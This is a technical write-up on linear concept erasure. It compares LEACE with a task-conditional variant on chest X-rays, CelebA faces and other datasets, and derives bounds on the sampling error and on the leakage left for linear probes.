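The forced shift may explain some poor results for small groups. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* reports worst-group accuracy, which is a classifier's accuracy on the combination of task class and concept class it handles worst. The results in the last column include an extra step that transforms the vectors before erasure so that erasing the concept removes less information about the task.

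| Dataset | No edit | LEACE | Transformation, then LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56.5% | 13.7% | 74.5% |
| Biographies | 78.8% | 59.5% | 81.6% |
| Tweets | 39.2% | 50.5% | 58.0% |
| Online comments | 53.3% | 52.6% | 60.6% |

The largest drop was on Waterbirds, where the task is to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds and the concept is the background, water or land. In most training pictures the background matches the bird, so the scores of waterbirds on water and landbirds on land would move towards each other, like those of the female nurses and male surgeons.

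### Erasing within each task class

He and colleagues propose task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), a variant that gives up overall guardedness and equalises the means within each task class. It applies ordinary LEACE to two artificial labels, T₁ and T₀. T₁ equals Z − r₁ for inputs in task class 1 and zero for all others, and T₀ is defined the same way for task class 0. The covariance of X with T₁ is qc₁ and with T₀ is (1 − q)c₀, so erasing both labels makes c₁ and c₀ zero.

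This removes at most two directions. Fitting the eraser requires both labels for every input, but the result is a single affine map that one can apply to new vectors without knowing either label. Afterwards, the edited vectors X′ satisfy

Cov(X′, Z) = (r₁ − r₀) Cov(X′, Y).

The remaining linear association with Z is therefore the part that the task label implies. For the nurses and surgeons, the original scores of 1 and 0 already meet this condition and reveal gender only to the extent that occupation does.

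Overall guardedness suits someone who wants linear scores to have the same average in both groups, even if the task suffers. It is the linear counterpart of demographic parity. Someone who accepts the task, and wants to hide only what the vectors reveal about the group beyond what the task label reveals, needs guardedness within task classes. This corresponds to equalised odds, which requires a classifier to have the same true positive and false positive rates in both groups. Guardedness within task classes is therefore closer to the measure used for the biographies, although equal average scores don't guarantee equal rates.

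### Chest tubes in X-rays

He and his colleagues tested both constraints on 19,237 chest X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a pneumothorax, a collapsed lung with air around it. The sensitive label was whether the image showed a chest tube, a sign of past treatment. A pneumothorax appeared in about 88% of the 1,423 images with a tube and in 11% of the others.

RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays, turned each image into a vector of 768 numbers. He and colleagues fitted the eraser on one group of patients, trained attackers on a second and tested them on a third, rotating the test group five times. The attackers were logistic regression and a small neural network. The first two rows of the table give results for whichever attacker did better on validation data. For comparisons within a diagnosis, the attacker also received the true diagnosis. All figures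 are AUROCs.

| | No edit | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the vector alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Same diagnosis, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

Among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker using the LEACE vectors could still rank images with a tube above images without one 77% of the time. A hospital could miss this leak if it compared only the overall AUROCs, which were 0.804 for the attack on the vectors alone and 0.886 for predicting the tube from the diagnosis alone.

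TC-LEACE hid the tube within a diagnosis about as well as LEACE, but lowered the linear classifier's AUROC on the task by only 0.042, compared with 0.176 for LEACE. Its practical benefit here was therefore better diagnosis. Neither eraser stopped the neural network from detecting the tube.

About 73% of LEACE's damage came from pairs in which one image showed a tube and the other did not. He and colleagues derived a formula for this damage by assuming that the task score is normally distributed with the same spread in all four label combinations. Suppose a pneumothorax raises the score by Δ standard deviations whether or not there is a tube. Let β be the difference between the pneumothorax rates with and without a tube, here 0.77. After overall erasure, images with both a pneumothorax and a tube score only (1 − β)Δ above images with neither.

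If Δ = 2, the AUROC for these pairs falls from 0.92 to 0.63. It rises to 0.99 for the opposite pairs, where the image with a pneumothorax shows no tube and the image without a pneumothorax shows one. But of all pairs that compare an image with a pneumothorax to one without, about 39% are of the first kind and only about 0.6% are of the second, so the losses far outweigh the gains.

Another defence made the leak worse. It uses regression to predict each vector from the sensitive label, then subtracts the prediction. This shifts the vectors of all images with a tube by one constant vector and those of all other images by another. The overall means become equal, but the shift adds a constant difference between the tube groups within each diagnosis. A neural network's AUROC within a diagnosis rose from 0.877 on unedited vectors to 0.944.

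### Faces with 85 pairs of attributes

The X-rays provide only one pair of labels. To vary the strength of the association, He and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people, each labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. They chose 100 pairs of attributes in advance, with one as the task and the other as the sensitive label, and kept the 85 pairs with enough images of every combination. The size of β ranged from 0 to 0.684, the value for smiling and high cheekbones.

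They computed vectors with four general-purpose image models and ran the main tests on 161,840 photographs of people they had not used to form their hypotheses. After LEACE, the AUROC for the sensitive attribute within a task class was still between 0.860 and 0.900. Most of this leakage was nonlinear. On vectors from CLIP, one of the four models, logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.579 over all pairs and 0.619 over the third of pairs with the strongest associations. We would expect such an increase from the law of total covariance.

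For those strongly associated pairs, comparisons between images with different sensitive labels lowered a linear task classifier's AUROC by 0.031 to 0.039 after LEACE. TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of this loss. For the third of pairs with the weakest associations, it did slightly worse than LEACE, by up to 0.0009, probably because it can remove two directions instead of one. Over all 85 pairs, the average improvement did not pass the significance test that He and colleagues had fixed in advance, which corrected for the number of hypotheses. The evidence for TC-LEACE therefore comes from strongly associated labels.

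The formula for the damage needs only measurements on the unedited vectors. It accounted for 92% to 96% of the variation in this loss across the face pairs. For the X-rays, it predicted a loss of 0.146, compared with an actual loss of 0.128. Someone can therefore estimate the damage from overall erasure before deciding whether to use it.

### What sampling error leaves behind

LEACE equalises the class means in the sample used to fit it. On new data from the same population, a small difference remains because the sample gives only an estimate of the direction to remove.

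He and colleagues estimate its size in whitened coordinates, where each class has a variance of about 1 in every direction. Let δ be the true mean difference and δ + ξ the estimate from n inputs, of which a share p belong to class 1. Each coordinate of the error ξ has a variance of about

1/(np) + 1/(n(1 − p)) = 1/(np(1 − p)).

Let Q be the projection that removes the estimated direction. Then Q(δ + ξ) = 0, so the true difference that survives is Qδ = −Qξ. It consists entirely of estimation error in the other d − 1 directions, and its squared length is about

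(d − 1)/(np(1 − p)).

The squared error therefore grows with d/n and does not depend on how strong the concept was, provided δ was large compared with ξ. With 768 dimensions and 10,000 inputs split 50/50, the remaining difference is about 0.55 standard deviations long. With the 255,710 training biographies in *Null It Out*, it would be about 0.11. If the classes are normally distributed, the best linear scores in the two cases would have AUROCs of about 0.65 and 0.53. Real attackers do worse because they have to estimate the remaining direction from their own data.

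In the face experiments, He and colleagues trained and tested a linear probe on the same data used to fit the eraser, and the probe's AUROC was exactly 0.5 for every pair and every model. On new photographs, linear attackers reached AUROCs of 0.538 to 0.554.

The first result follows from the theorem, so it is not evidence about new data. An eraser fitted on only 20 photographs would pass the same test. In 768 dimensions its estimated direction would be mostly noise, so it could leave most of the true difference in place. A useful test needs separate data for fitting the eraser, training the attacker and measuring the attacker's success. Even then, the result applies only to that attacker.

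In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel and colleagues defined guardedness separately for distributions and finite datasets, and left guarantees for finite datasets to future work. The d/n estimate is a rule of thumb, not a guarantee.

Erasing within task classes increases sampling error, because it requires estimating a separate direction for each class. The fitting data included only about 100 X-rays with a tube but no pneumothorax. Among X-rays without a pneumothorax, logistic regression detected tubes slightly better after TC-LEACE (AUROC 0.651) than after LEACE (0.608).

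To separate sampling error from the conflict between the two constraints, He and colleagues also fitted the erasers on the same vectors they then attacked. After TC-LEACE, logistic regression fell to 0.502 in cases without a pneumothorax and 0.483 in cases with one, both close to chance. After LEACE, it reached 0.564 and 0.530, so more data would not remove all of LEACE's leakage within a diagnosis. A hospital that has both labels for every vector it plans to release can fit TC-LEACE on exactly those vectors and avoid most of the sampling error.

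### A different population

A larger sample does not help if the new data come from a different population. *Null It Out* explicitly assumes that training and test data share a distribution, and Ravfogel and colleagues note that this is hard to achieve in practice.

A change in the mix of groups alone can break overall guardedness. Suppose someone uses the edited scores from the table of nurses and surgeons in a hospital where half of each profession are women. Women there average (0.4 − 0.6)/2 = −0.1 and men average (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. The means now differ by 0.6, although no individual group's scores have changed.

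Gender stays guarded within each occupation after such a change, as long as the mean vector for each combination of occupation and gender stays the same. Nurses still score 1 and surgeons 0, whether they are women or men. In the new hospital the scores average 0.5 for both genders, so gender is also guarded overall.

### A bound for nearly equal means

The proof by Jensen's inequality also limits what a linear predictor can gain when the means are only nearly equal. Suppose that moving the scores by a distance t changes the loss by at most Gt, and that the weights W never lengthen a vector by more than a factor of B. Let μ_i be the mean of class i and μ the overall mean. As before, replacing the scores in each class by their average can't raise the loss:

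E[L(b + WX, Z)] ≥ Σ_i p_i L(b + Wμ_i, i).

Now replace each μ_i by μ. This moves the scores by at most B‖μ_i − μ‖ and therefore changes the loss by at most GB‖μ_i − μ‖. The result is a constant predictor, whose loss is at least L_triv. Hence

L_triv − E[L(b + WX, Z)] ≤ GB Σ_i p_i ‖μ_i − μ‖.

The gain over the best constant guess is at most GB times the average distance of the class means from the overall mean. With two classes, that average distance is 2p(1 − p)‖δ‖. For cross-entropy with a single score, G = 1, so the gain is at most B‖δ‖/2 when the two classes are equally common.

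In the three-point dataset with class B shifted right by 0.3, a weight of 0.3 can gain at most 0.3 × 0.3/2 = 0.045, and the actual gain was 0.011. The bound does not cover squared error unless one also limits the scores, because the slope of squared error has no maximum.

### Why the weights need a limit

Without a limit on the weights, a tiny difference in means can allow almost perfect prediction. Suppose every input in class A is 0, every input in class B is 0.001, and the classes are equally common. A constant guess has an expected cross-entropy of 0.693, and a weight of at most 1 can reduce it by at most 0.0005. But with a weight of 20,000, the score 20,000(x − 0.0005) is −10 for A and 10 for B, which reduces the expected cross-entropy to about 0.00005.

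The gap between the means therefore matters only relative to the spread within the classes. In the first section's example, one coordinate averaged 0.31 for women and 0.27 for men. Suppose the two genders are equally common and the coordinate is normally distributed with the same spread for each. The best threshold is then 54% accurate if the standard deviation is 0.2, and 99.997% accurate if it is 0.005. Whitening accounts for this by expressing every difference in units of spread.

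Ordinary training often limits the weights through a penalty. The logistic attackers in the experiments by He and colleagues minimised cross-entropy plus ‖w‖²/(2Cn), with C = 1. For a 50/50 label, the bound shows what this penalty achieves. The fitted weights must do at least as well as zero weights, so their gain is at least ‖w‖²/(2Cn). The gain is also at most ‖w‖‖δ‖/2, where δ is the mean difference in the attacker's training data. Together these give

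‖w‖ ≤ Cn‖δ‖ and gain ≤ Cn‖δ‖²/2.

With 10,000 inputs and a mean difference of 0.001, the gain is at most 0.005. With a million inputs, the limit rises to 0.5 because the penalty weakens as the number of inputs grows.

A probe can separate the classes perfectly while barely improving cross-entropy. If all inputs in class A are at 0 and all those in class B are at 0.001, any positive weight gives the inputs in B higher scores than those in A. A penalised probe trained on 10,000 such inputs would have an AUROC of 1, although its cross-entropy would be barely lower than that of a constant guess.
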